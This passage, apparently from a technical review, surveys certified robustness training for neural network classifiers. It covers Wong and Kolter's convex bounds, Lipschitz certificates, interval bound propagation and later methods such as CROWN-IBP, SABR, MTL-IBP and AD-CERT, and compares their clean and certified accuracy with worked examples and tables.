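These constraints are all linear, so finding the smallest margin over the enlarged set is a linear program. Standard solvers handle linear programs well, but solving one for every example and every wrong class would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead use each program's dual, a companion problem for which any valid solution gives a lower bound on the minimum. This dual has almost the same structure as the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training, so one backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a valid bound. The same calculation, applied layer by layer, gives the limits ℓ and u.

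A made-up network with one feature shows how much each step loses. The feature is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, so the altered value x′ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Unit A outputs ReLU(x′ − 0.5), unit B outputs ReLU(x′ − 0.4), and the margin is 0.25 + 2A − B.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 0.15 |
| Linear program over the triangles | 0.10 |
| One backward pass | 0.05 |
| Each unit's range taken separately | −0.05 |

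The exact minimum occurs at x′ = 0.5, where A is 0 and B is 0.1. B's input ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so the triangle relaxation allows B an output of up to 0.15 at that point, which lowers the margin to 0.10. The backward pass uses a valid but suboptimal dual solution, which lowers the margin by another 0.05. The margin is still positive, so the input is certified. Interval bounds fail to certify it because they track only each unit's range, and so combine A's minimum of 0 with B's maximum of 0.3, although the two cannot occur together.

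### Training on the bound

For each training example, Wong and Kolter compute a lower bound on the margin over every other class, then apply the usual loss function to these bounds. This gives an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ball, which ordinary gradient-based training can minimise. The objective has no separate term for unaltered examples, so clean accuracy improves only as a by-product.

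A small test used 12 randomly labeled points in a square, at least 0.16 apart, and trained with ε = 0.08. The robust network classified every point correctly under any change within ε, while the network from standard training misclassified some points after such changes. The method can therefore find a fully robust classifier in a simple case where one exists.

Training on the bound also changes what the network computes. The bound includes a penalty proportional to ε that discourages large weights on the path from the input. Wong and Kolter attribute their digit network's sparse filters, some of which are all zeros, to this penalty. In the third layer, about 90% of the units output zero everywhere in the ball around a training example. Units that stay on or off throughout the ball keep the bound tight but make the network less flexible. This probably lowers accuracy a little on easy data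 and more on hard data.

### The loss on four datasets

Wong and Kolter tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, HAR and SVHN. HAR is a table of features computed from smartphone sensor readings, and the task is to recognise what the person carrying the phone is doing. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. They used the same small convolutional network for the three image tasks and a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units for HAR.

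Errors are percentages of the test set, listed for the standard network and then the robust one. The attack is projected gradient descent, which searches the ball by repeatedly following the gradient of the loss. The last column gives the share of test examples without a certificate, which is an upper bound on the robust error.

| Dataset | ε | Clean error | Loss (points) | Error under attack | Certified bound on robust error |
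|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07 → 1.80 | 0.73 | 81.68 → 4.11 | 100 → 5.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36 → 21.73 | 12.37 | 81.85 → 31.63 | 100 → 34.53 |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95 → 7.80 | 2.85 | 63.82 → 21.52 | 81.56 → 21.90 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01 → 20.38 | 4.37 | 83.43 → 33.74 | 100 → 40.67 |

(For SVHN, the paper's text gives the bound as 42.09.)

Random variation in the test samples does not explain any of these losses. With 10,000 test images, two standard errors are 0.3 points for MNIST and 1.0 for Fashion-MNIST. The paper does not give the sizes of the other two test sets, but about 620 examples would be enough for either loss to exceed two standard errors.

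The accuracy loss on Fashion-MNIST is 17 times the loss on MNIST, although both use the same network, training settings, ε, image format and number of images. Much of the difference must therefore come from the data. A likely reason is that most MNIST pixels are either black or white.

At least 7.5 of the 12.4 points lost on Fashion-MNIST come from this network and its training, not from the data. At the same ε and in the same norm, the robust trees of Andriushchenko and Hein had a clean error of 14.2% and a robust error of 23.2%, both far lower than the network's. Wong and Kolter suspect that the network is too small, because they saw no overfitting during training. They reach a similar conclusion for SVHN, where standard accuracy falls by 4.4 points even at an ε of 0.01.

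On HAR, by contrast, adding layers did not help. The certified bound is also nearly exact there, since the attack succeeded on 21.52% of the examples and the bound failed to certify only 21.90%. Almost none of the uncertified examples were robust, so a loose bound cannot explain the network's high robust error. Training on the bound may still have produced a worse network than another method would have.

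An appendix reports HAR networks of the same size at several values of ε. The losses below are relative to the standard network's clean error of 4.95%.

| ε | Clean error | Loss (points) | Error under attack | Certified bound on robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.20 | 4.25 | 22.20 | 22.80 |
| 0.1 | 15.74 | 10.79 | 36.62 | 37.09 |
| 0.25 | 47.66 | 42.71 | 64.24 | 64.47 |
| 0.5 | 47.08 | 42.13 | 67.32 | 67.86 |
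| 1 | 81.80 | 76.85 | 81.80 | 81.80 |

The attack in this table takes a single gradient step. At ε = 0.05, the clean error is 1.4 points higher than in the main results, which raises the loss from 2.85 to 4.25 points. The paper does not explain the difference, but each loss comes from only one or two training runs. Doubling ε to 0.1 raises the loss to about 11 points. At ε = 1, all three errors are identical, as they would be for a network that gives every input the same answer. The paper doesn't state the range of the HAR features, so an ε of 0.05 there may not be comparable to 0.05 on the diabetes data.

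### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if

‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L ‖x − z‖ for all inputs x and z.

Moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most Lr. Distances for the networks below are in the l2 norm.

The certificate follows from the margin between the two highest scores, s₁ and s₂. If the input moves by r, the highest score can fall by at most Lr and any other score can rise by at most Lr. The predicted class cannot change as long as 2Lr is less than s₁ − s₂, so the certified radius is

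R = (s₁ − s₂)/(2L).

With scores of 3.0 and 1.8 and L = 2, the radius is 1.2/4 = 0.3. The formula assumes that the higher score falls and the lower one rises, both at the maximum rate, which may be impossible. If the difference between the two scores can change by at most 3 per unit of distance, the radius grows to 1.2/3 = 0.4. This tighter version requires a separate constant for each pair of classes and a check of the predicted class against every other class.

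Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to compute. A layer's operator norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so the product of the layers' operator norms bounds the constant of the whole network. For nine layers that each stretch vectors by up to 2, the product is 512, and the certified radii shrink accordingly. The bound is therefore useful mainly for networks whose training limits how much they stretch their inputs. Certification is fast because the bound is computed once per network, and certifying an input then requires only its scores.

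### Whether the loss function is to blame

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that restricting a network's Lipschitz constant does not itself reduce accuracy, although many researchers consider networks with a small constant less accurate than ordinary ones. Dividing all the scores of a network with a Lipschitz constant of L by L gives a network with a constant of 1 that makes the same predictions, because the order of the scores does not change. They also prove that if the classes are at least some positive distance apart, a network with a constant of 1 can classify every example correctly.

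Rescaling doesn't enlarge the certified radii, though, because the margins shrink by the same factor as the constant. The argument therefore shows that a small constant is compatible with high accuracy, but not that high accuracy is compatible with a certificate at a particular ε.

What changes under the restriction is the effect of the loss function. For two classes, the usual loss is

log(1 + exp(−τ y f(x))),

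where y is +1 or −1 and τ, the temperature, is normally 1. An ordinary network can reduce this loss simply by scaling up its scores. Béthune and colleagues observed this on MNIST, where the weights' largest operator norm grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while accuracy stayed at about 99%. A network with a constant of 1 cannot scale up its scores, so τ determines what training pays attention to. The next table shows how much the loss falls when one example's score (times y) rises by 0.4, in two made-up cases.

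| Change in score | τ = 1 | τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| From −0.2 to 0.2, which corrects an error | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| From 0.2 to 0.6, which widens a correct margin | 0.16 | 0.018 |

At τ = 1, widening a margin is worth almost as much as correcting an error, so training will leave a few hard examples misclassified to push many easy ones further from the boundary. At τ = 20, correcting the error is worth over 200 times as much. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average margin regardless of how many examples are misclassified. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be almost as bad as guessing, even when the classes do not overlap.

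Their most detailed figures are for CIFAR-10. They trained the same network at different temperatures and measured certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Accuracies are in per cent.

| τ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 |
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 |

Changing τ alone moves clean accuracy by 22 points. The default of 1 is a poor choice at this radius, because τ = 2 gives higher clean and certified accuracy. Raising τ from 2 to 4 adds another 5 points of clean accuracy and loses less than 2 points of certified accuracy. Above 4, each further point of clean accuracy comes with a much larger loss of certified accuracy. The best τ also depends on how the features are scaled, because the scores of these networks grow with distances in the input.

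Béthune and colleagues trained 12 networks on Fashion-MNIST, holding each one's temperature τ fixed for 200 passes through the data, then gradually doubling or halving it over another 200. One network went from τ = 1 to τ = 2, and another from τ = 4 to τ = 2. They reached validation accuracies of 77.5% and 77.2% and gave the same answer on 93.5% of the validation images. A network's trade-off between accuracy and average margin seemed to depend on the final τ and not on the starting one, as the argument predicts.

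The two networks' accuracy of about 77% is still about 13 points below the 90.6% that Wong and Kolter's standard network reached on the same dataset. Both were only about 78% accurate on their training images, so overfitting is not the cause. A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not prevent a close fit either. In another experiment, Béthune and colleagues trained such a network to 99.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, using τ = 256. The low temperature is therefore a plausible reason for the low accuracy on Fashion-MNIST.

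The experiment doesn't confirm that a higher temperature would close the gap, because it includes no unconstrained network and the paper plots the accuracies at other temperatures without listing them. Béthune and colleagues also found that wider networks had both higher accuracy and larger margins at every temperature schedule they tried, so network size matters as well as the loss function. Their evidence supports a narrower claim than the theory might suggest, which is that a badly chosen loss setting can lose a lot of accuracy and a good one still leaves a trade-off that a larger network can improve.

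### A formally verified certifier

A Lipschitz certificate can be wrong if the program that computes the constant has errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found such errors in the certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had released with a 2021 training method. In one test, they took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This leaves the predictions and the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but the program computed a constant that was far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial changes within that radius for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

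Their own certifier comes with a machine-checked proof that the code does what the mathematics requires. It approaches each operator norm from above, so stopping early only loosens the bound, whereas the earlier program approaches from below and can stop at a value that is too low. The verified certifier also calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. However, the proof assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic too, which a deployed network does not.

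Tobler and colleagues trained networks with Leino and colleagues' method, which adds an extra output that has the highest score whenever a prediction can't be certified. Training treats a correct but uncertified answer as an error. The networks have only fully connected ReLU layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. In the table, the third column gives clean accuracy as a percentage, the fourth gives the percentage of predictions that are certified, whether right or wrong, and the last gives the percentage that are both certified and correct.

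| Dataset | ε (l2) | Clean accuracy | Certified predictions | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.74 | 95.40 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1 | 83.65 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 46.12 | 35.95 |

The verified program certifies almost as much accuracy as the unverified one, whose figures on the same networks were at most 0.22 percentage points higher. The certificates are also fairly tight. On MNIST, the verified program certified 95.74% of predictions, and attacks showed that at most about 97.5% could be robust.

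The paper doesn't report results for a matching standard network on any of the three datasets, so it doesn't directly measure how much clean accuracy the robust networks lose. The ordinary MNIST network used to test the earlier program had an accuracy of 98.45%. If that network is a fair comparison, the robust network loses no measurable accuracy, but the paper doesn't say whether the two have the same architecture.

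For Fashion-MNIST, Tobler and colleagues describe their robust network's 89.1% accuracy as on par with ordinary fully connected networks, citing a notebook on GitHub as evidence. Wong and Kolter's standard convolutional network was 1.5 points more accurate, which is more than the sampling error of about 0.9 points. The robust network therefore loses little or no accuracy compared with an ordinary fully connected network, and about 1.5 points compared with a convolutional one. Tobler and colleagues also trained the robust network with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. An ordinary network trained on the same augmented images might be more accurate than the notebook's.

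On CIFAR-10, the network is about 30 points less accurate than the best networks trained for this kind of certificate. Tobler and colleagues suggest that fully connected ReLU networks may be too limited to be both accurate and robust on that dataset.

### Why the Fashion-MNIST results differ so much

Wong and Kolter's robust network had a clean accuracy of 78.3% on Fashion-MNIST, and Tobler and colleagues' network had 89.1%. The two certificates cover different changes, so we can't attribute the whole 10.8-point difference to better methods.

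Wong and Kolter's certificate covers changes of up to 0.1 in all 784 pixels at once. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an l2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, which is 11 times the radius of 0.25 that Tobler and colleagues certify. Within that radius, if all the pixels change equally, each can change by less than 0.009. As with the smoothed stumps, neither certificate implies the other. But a network that only has to resist small l2 changes can still use faint patterns spread over many pixels, which an l-infinity change of 0.1 can erase.

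The networks also differ in architecture and training. Wong and Kolter used a small convolutional network and 100 passes through the data, while Tobler and colleagues used 12 hidden layers, 500 passes and augmented images. Wong and Kolter's bound also works for the l2 norm, with a small change to one term, but they tested only the l-infinity norm. Training both methods in both norms would show how much each factor contributes.

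Andriushchenko and Hein's trees reach a clean accuracy of 85.8% at an l-infinity ε of 0.1, so the harder certificate does not force accuracy down to 78.3%. As a rough limit, if a network could match the trees, the change of norm would account for at most 3.3 of the 10.8 points, and the rest would come from the architecture and training.

### Networks on tabular data

There is much less evidence for networks on tables. A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no paper that reports the clean accuracy of a certified network next to that of a standard one on tabular data. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studies attacks and defences, not certificates. HAR, with a loss of 3 to 4 points at ε = 0.05, therefore remains the clearest measurement for a network on a feature table. Sensor features may not be typical of tables, since they all come from the same few signals.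 Medical or financial tables often combine unrelated measurements with categories, so the HAR result is weak evidence of how much accuracy a certified network would lose on those.

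## Interval-trained networks on MNIST

Papers from 2018 to 2026 report clean and certified accuracy for MNIST networks at the same two l-infinity radii, ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. Most of the methods rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), which is looser than Wong and Kolter's convex bound but much faster. The networks lose between 0.25 and 2 points of clean accuracy. Better tuning explains more of the recent improvement than new methods do.

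### Passing ranges through a network

IBP replaces every number in the network with a range. An input feature x becomes the range from x − ε to x + ε, and each layer turns the ranges it receives into ranges for its outputs. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe a range by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b then gives

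μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For ReLU, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the range. The whole calculation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network.

A made-up two-unit network shows where the ranges become too wide. Its input features are x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and ε is 0.1. Unit A outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂), unit B outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the margin is A − B − 0.5.

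| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Margin | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

The lower end of IBP's range for the margin is negative, so IBP cannot certify the input, even though the input is robust. Neither unit's input falls below zero, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. IBP gives a range twice as wide because it combines A's minimum, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with B's maximum, which requires x₁ = 0.7.

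The error in interval bounds grows with depth. Suppose ten layers in a row each compute the sum and the difference of their two inputs, with constants that keep every unit positive. The computed interval doubles in radius at each layer, growing from ε to 1,024ε. Two such layers together only double each input, apart from the added constants, so the true radius after ten layers is 32ε.

### Training on the ranges

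To train with IBP, Gowal and colleagues give the correct class the lowest score in its range and every other class the highest score in its range, then apply the usual loss function. (They fold the last layer into the margin, as in the example above, which makes the bound slightly tighter.) The full training loss is

κ × loss on the unaltered image + (1 − κ) × loss on the worst-case scores.

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ to ½ or 0 and raises ε to its target. Without the gradual increase in ε, no network trained for ε = 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy. That is the share of 1s in the test set, so these networks probably gave every image the same answer.

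IBP works better than the example suggests because training changes the network to suit the bound. The radius adds up the absolute effect of every path from input to output, so two paths that cancel each other out still widen the interval. The example network could compute the same margin with a single unit, ReLU(2x₂), which would make the interval exact. Training favours weights of this kind. For the network that Gowal and colleagues tested at ε = 0.3, IBP alone bounded the robust error at 8.21%, and a solver for exact verification lowered this bound only to 8.05%.

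Training for narrow intervals also restricts the network more than robustness requires. When a prediction is robust but the intervals are too wide to prove it, the loss is still high, and training shrinks weights that weren't making the prediction vulnerable. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their robust networks were extremely sparse. They concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can compute, so larger networks are often preferable.

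Their network had a clean error of 1.06% and a robust error of at most 2.23% at ε = 0.1, and 1.66% and at most 8.05% at ε = 0.3. Their standard network had a clean error of 0.65%, so the interval-trained networks lost 0.41 and 1.01 points of clean accuracy. They reported the same network at ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, because training at 0.4 gave the best results for all three. Its certified accuracy was 95.5% at 0.2, 92.0% at 0.3 and 85.1% at 0.4. A network trained at 0.3 might have lost less clean accuracy.

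Gowal and colleagues also trained networks with a later version of Wong and Kolter's convex bound, which is tighter than IBP. At ε = 0.1, clean error was 1.08%, almost the same as with IBP. At ε = 0.3, it was 13.52%, a loss of nearly 13 points, and the network was much less accurate than the one trained with IBP. One reason is that the convex bound is slow to compute. For a small network, one pass through the training data took two minutes, compared with 3.5 seconds for IBP, and the convex bound was too slow to use on the largest architecture. Another reason is that tighter bounds can make the training loss jump or react sharply to small changes in the weights, as Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) report from earlier research in *CTBENCH*.

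### What later methods changed

CROWN-IBP, introduced in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), uses intervals for the hidden layers but bounds the final output with linear functions of the input. In the made-up network, x₁ cancels when both units are written in terms of x₁ and x₂, so the linear bound gives the exact minimum of 0.1. Training starts with this tighter bound and shifts towards plain intervals as ε rises. The linear bound stabilises early training, and the intervals keep training fast.

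In 2021, Shi and colleagues improved plain IBP without changing the bound. They scaled the initial weights so that the ranges would not grow too large from layer to layer, added a penalty that controls how many units are active, and normalised each layer's values. These changes shortened the period over which ε is gradually raised, and later IBP methods adopted them.

SABR, from *Certified Training* (2022), computes training intervals for a small box instead of the whole l-infinity ball. An attack first finds a harmful point in the ball, and the box is centred on that point, shifted if necessary to stay inside the ball. In the made-up network, the margin is lowest at x₂ = 0.3. A box of half the usual radius, centred on x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.35, contains this worst case. IBP gives a lower bound of 0 for the box, compared with −0.1 for the whole ball and a true minimum of 0.1. The training loss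 is therefore closer to the true worst-case loss, so training restricts the network less. But a small box may miss the worst point, so the training loss no longer bounds the worst case. After training, a verifier checks the network over the whole ball to certify it.

TAPS, a 2023 method, splits the network instead. It passes intervals through the first layers and runs an attack on the remaining ones, so the overestimate from the first part and the underestimate from the second partly cancel out.

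MTL-IBP simply adds the two kinds of loss. As *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) defines it, the loss is

(1 − α) × loss at the attacked input + α × IBP loss.

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is plain IBP. Mao and colleagues used α = 0.02 for ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5 for ε = 0.3. For SABR, they trained with a box that had 40% of the ball's radius for ε = 0.1 and 80% for ε = 0.3. Networks therefore need to be restricted much less by intervals when ε is small. They also measured how close each trained network's intervals were to the tightest possible ones. At ε = 0.1, the methods with looser intervals consistently had higher certified accuracy, but at ε = 0.3 there was no clear pattern.

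The newest method, AD-CERT, uses a second network to set the targets for the attack half of this sum. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a teacher on attacked images, without trying to make it certifiable. They then train a student of the same architecture to give each attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered image, and add the IBP loss as before. If the teacher gives an image a probability of 0.90 of being a 4 and 0.09 of being a 9, the student's attack loss is lowest when its score for 4 exceeds its score for 9 by log(0.90/0.09) = 2.3. With an ordinary label, a larger gap would always lower the loss further, even on images the network already classifies safely.

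### Accuracy from 2018 to 2026

The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent, with the loss in clean accuracy in percentage points. The 2018 losses are relative to Gowal and colleagues' standard network, which has 99.35% clean accuracy. The others are relative to a seven-layer standard network with 99.50% clean accuracy from CTBench, Mao and colleagues' benchmark.

| Year | Method | ε = 0.1 | Loss | ε = 0.3 | Loss |
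|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Plain IBP | 98.94, 97.77 | 0.41 | 98.34, 91.95 | 1.01 |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP (faster version) | 98.83, 97.76 | 0.67 | 98.18, 92.98 | 1.32 |
| 2021 | Plain IBP, improved | 98.84, 97.95 | 0.66 | 97.67, 93.10 | 1.83 |
| 2022 | SABR | 99.23, 98.22 | 0.27 | 98.75, 93.40 | 0.75 |
| 2023 | TAPS | 99.19, 98.39 | 0.31 | 97.94, 93.62 | 1.56 |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | 99.25, 98.38 | 0.25 | 98.80, 93.62 | 0.70 |
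| 2024 | Plain IBP, retuned | 98.87, 98.26 | 0.63 | 98.54, 93.80 | 0.96 |
| 2024 | CROWN-IBP, retuned | 98.94, 98.21 | 0.56 | 98.48, 93.90 | 1.02 |
| 2024 | SABR, retuned | 99.08, 98.40 | 0.42 | 98.66, 93.68 | 0.84 |
| 2024 | TAPS, retuned | 99.16, 98.52 | 0.34 | 98.56, 93.95 | 0.94 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 99.18, 98.37 | 0.32 | 98.74, 93.90 | 0.76 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 99.25, 98.53 | 0.25 | 98.85, 93.98 | 0.65 |

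At ε = 0.3, the published loss of clean accuracy rose from 1.01 points in 2018 to 1.83 in 2021, then fell to 0.70 in 2023 and 0.65 in 2026. Certified accuracy also rose by more than a point from 2018 to 2021, so the 2021 network traded clean accuracy for robustness. The 2026 network exceeds the 2018 one by 0.5 points in clean accuracy and 2.0 points in certified accuracy. Both gains are larger than sampling noise on 10,000 images. At ε = 0.1, the loss fell from 0.41 points to 0.25.

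Increasing ε from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers certified accuracy far more than clean accuracy. For MTL-IBP as published, the loss in clean accuracy grows from 0.25 to 0.70 points, while certified accuracy falls by 4.8 points. For AD-CERT, the loss in clean accuracy grows from 0.25 to 0.65 points, while certified accuracy falls by 4.6 points.

AD-CERT loses 0.65 ± 0.26 points at ε = 0.3 and 0.25 ± 0.22 at ε = 0.1, where the ± values are two standard errors calculated by the unpaired formula. The smaller loss amounts to 25 images. On CIFAR-10, the retuned MTL-IBP network loses 37 points at ε = 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 54.3% compared with 91.3% for the standard network.

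### How much of the improvement comes from tuning

Papers on certified training usually copy earlier methods' results from the original publications, even though the training schedules, verifiers and amount of tuning differ. For CTBench, Mao and colleagues implemented the methods in one program, used the same architecture and verifier for all of them, and tuned the settings of each. They also corrected errors in how earlier programs normalised the layers' values during training.

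Retuning narrowed the gaps between methods. At ε = 0.3, MTL-IBP's published clean accuracy was 1.13 points higher than plain IBP's, and its certified accuracy was 0.52 points higher. After retuning, the differences were 0.20 and 0.10 points. Plain IBP's clean accuracy rose by 0.87 points, which cut its accuracy loss almost in half.

The remaining advantage in certified accuracy may be due to chance. When Mao and colleagues trained each method three times with different random starting points, plain IBP and MTL-IBP both averaged 93.82% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.21 points. Clean accuracy differed more consistently, averaging 98.55% for plain IBP and 98.75% for MTL-IBP, each with a standard deviation of 0.02 points. Mixing in an attack loss therefore seems to preserve a little clean accuracy, about 20 more correctly classified images in 10,000.

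*Certified Training* originally reported that SABR strictly improved on all existing certified training methods across the common benchmarks. In CTBench, however, SABR's certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 93.68%, slightly below plain IBP's 93.80%, though its clean accuracy was still higher. AD-CERT's lead over the retuned TAPS network is also fragile. The lead is three certified images at ε = 0.3 and one at ε = 0.1, and Melis and colleagues used a different verifier.

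The effect of better settings is hard to separate from that of the corrected program. For plain IBP at ε = 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. CTBench reached 93.18% with the same settings and 93.80% after tuning, which suggests that tuning accounted for most of the gain. However, the published figure was the best of three runs, while the other two came from one fixed starting point, and Mao and colleagues warn that some of the better settings were only possible after the corrections.

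CTBench tuned for certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus, which is probably why SABR and MTL-IBP have slightly lower clean accuracy there than in their original papers. A search for low clean-accuracy loss would have picked different settings, so Kaulen and colleagues compare whole Pareto fronts.

### A separate radius for each image

The methods so far train for robustness up to the same ε on every image. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) introduced ACERT, which uses smaller radii for difficult images. At each training step, it finds the largest radius at which IBP can still certify the image, up to a fixed limit, and computes the IBP loss at that radius. Training then aims to increase the radius. An image near the boundary between two digits gets a small radius, so it no longer forces the network to give up accuracy elsewhere. Finding the radius takes a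 few extra passes, so each training step takes about 3.3 times as long as with plain IBP.

The paper compares networks on MNIST, with a limit of 0.4, by clean accuracy (in per cent) and the average certified radius over the test images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Loss (points) | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.24 | – | 0.000 |
| Plain IBP (2021 version) | 97.61 | 1.63 | 0.379 |
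| CROWN-IBP | 98.20 | 1.04 | 0.381 |
| SABR | 98.75 | 0.49 | 0.349 |
| ACERT | 98.42 | 0.82 | 0.380 |

ACERT loses half as much accuracy as plain IBP at almost the same average certified radius. It classifies 22 more images correctly than CROWN-IBP. The comparison with SABR is less fair, because the paper certified every network with IBP alone. SABR's training does not keep the intervals tight over the whole ball, so its true radii are probably larger than the certified ones. The SABR network also has exactly the same clean accuracy as the published network for ε = 0.3, so it may not have been trained for changes of up to 0.4.

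An average radius can't be converted into certified accuracy at a single ε. An average of 0.38 could come from 95 images with a radius of 0.4 and five with a radius of zero, or from 100 images with a radius of 0.38. At ε = 0.39, certified accuracy would be 95% in the first case and zero in the second. For ACERT, the average implies only that at least 80% of the images have a certificate at ε = 0.3, so the result can't be added to the record above.

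The smallest losses depend on which standard network is used as the baseline. The paper's standard network has the same type of seven-layer architecture as the one in CTBench, but its clean accuracy is 99.24% rather than 99.50%. This difference of 0.26 points is as large as the loss of MTL-IBP or AD-CERT at ε = 0.1, so neither method loses any accuracy when measured against the weaker network.

### The gap between clean and certified accuracy

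The best networks at ε = 0.3 classify almost 99% of unaltered images correctly but are certified robust on only 94%. Mao and colleagues ran a strong attack on every network and gave the verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image, so their results show how many of the correctly classified but uncertified images are vulnerable and how many are undecided. The table gives counts out of 10,000 images for the retuned networks.

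| Network | ε | Wrong when unaltered | Attack succeeds | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP | 0.1 | 113 | 60 | 1 | 9,826 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.1 | 82 | 74 | 7 | 9,837 |
| Plain IBP | 0.3 | 146 | 424 | 50 | 9,380 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.3 | 126 | 419 | 65 | 9,390 |

For MTL-IBP at ε = 0.3, the gap between standard and certified accuracy is 484 images, and the attack succeeded on 419 of them. A perfect verifier could therefore certify at most the other 65, which would raise certified accuracy by 0.65 points.

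The networks fail on largely the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods at ε = 0.3 and found 452 images that no network could certify, nearly three quarters of each network's failures. If the failures were independent, we would expect none. A smaller, five-layer network trained with plain IBP shared 526 of its 771 failures with the seven-layer one, when about 48 would be expected by chance. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are inherently difficult, but all six methods rely on intervals, so the failures may also reflect a shared weakness in training. Images of different digits in MNIST are far enough apart that the data alone do not make these errors unavoidable.

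At ε = 0.3 in CTBench, ordinary adversarial training, which does not use intervals, reached 99.43% clean accuracy and 93.83% accuracy under attack. A stronger variant called EDAC reached 99.51% and 95.02%. Certified networks are about as robust to attacks, at 94.3% to 94.7%, so requiring a certificate does not seem to reduce robustness much on this dataset. Gowal and colleagues reported 96.3% under attack for an adversarially trained network, but they used a different attack, which may have missed more harmful changes.

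The two kinds of training differ more in clean accuracy. The teacher for AD-CERT at ε = 0.3 is the ordinary adversarially trained network, which is only 0.07 points less accurate than the standard one. The certified student is another 0.58 points less accurate, although its accuracy under attack is 0.8 points higher than the teacher's. Nearly all of AD-CERT's loss in clean accuracy therefore appears when the network is trained to be provably robust. The teacher's true robustness is unknown because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within the time limit.

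## Choosing the model and the value of epsilon

The measured loss of clean accuracy depends on which model researchers keep and which ε they choose to certify. On some datasets, these two choices change the loss more than the training method does.

### Searching for a whole front

In a made-up example, model A has a clean accuracy of 98% and a certified accuracy of 90%, model B has 97% and 93%, and model C has 96% and 92%. B beats C on both accuracies, so it dominates C, and only A and B are on the Pareto front.

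Kaulen and colleagues search for whole fronts, so they need a number that grows when a front improves. They use the area covered by all accuracy pairs that at least one candidate matches or beats on both accuracies. For A alone, the area is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882. B adds a strip 0.97 wide and 0.03 high, for a total of 0.911, and C adds nothing. A fourth candidate with 97.5% and 92% would also be on the front but would add only 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001.

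Each trial in the search is a full training run with its own learning rate, training schedule, regularisation, training ε and weight on robustness. The first ten trials are random. A statistical model then predicts both accuracies for untried settings, with uncertainties, and the search tries the settings with the largest expected gain in area. Kaulen and colleagues ran three searches of 100 trials for each method and merged the three fronts. They also set a minimum for each accuracy so that the search did not waste trials on accurate networks with almost no certificates.

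Exact verification of 300 networks per method would take too long, so during the search Kaulen and colleagues used three fast bounds. They started with the fastest and tried a slower one only on images that the faster ones could not certify. They ran an exact verifier only on networks from the merged front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image (300 on MNIST). If a front had more than five networks, they grouped those with nearly identical results and verified one from each group.

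This shortcut can miss good candidates. For the finalists on two larger image datasets, the rank correlation between certified accuracy from the fast bounds and from the exact verifier averaged 0.76, but it was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The correlations may be higher across all trials, since finalists tend to differ less than randomly chosen settings.

### How far the loss varies along a front

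The search found the networks below on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Kaulen and colleagues did not train a standard network, so the accuracy losses are relative to the 99.50% clean accuracy of CTBench's standard network, which has the same type of seven-layer architecture.

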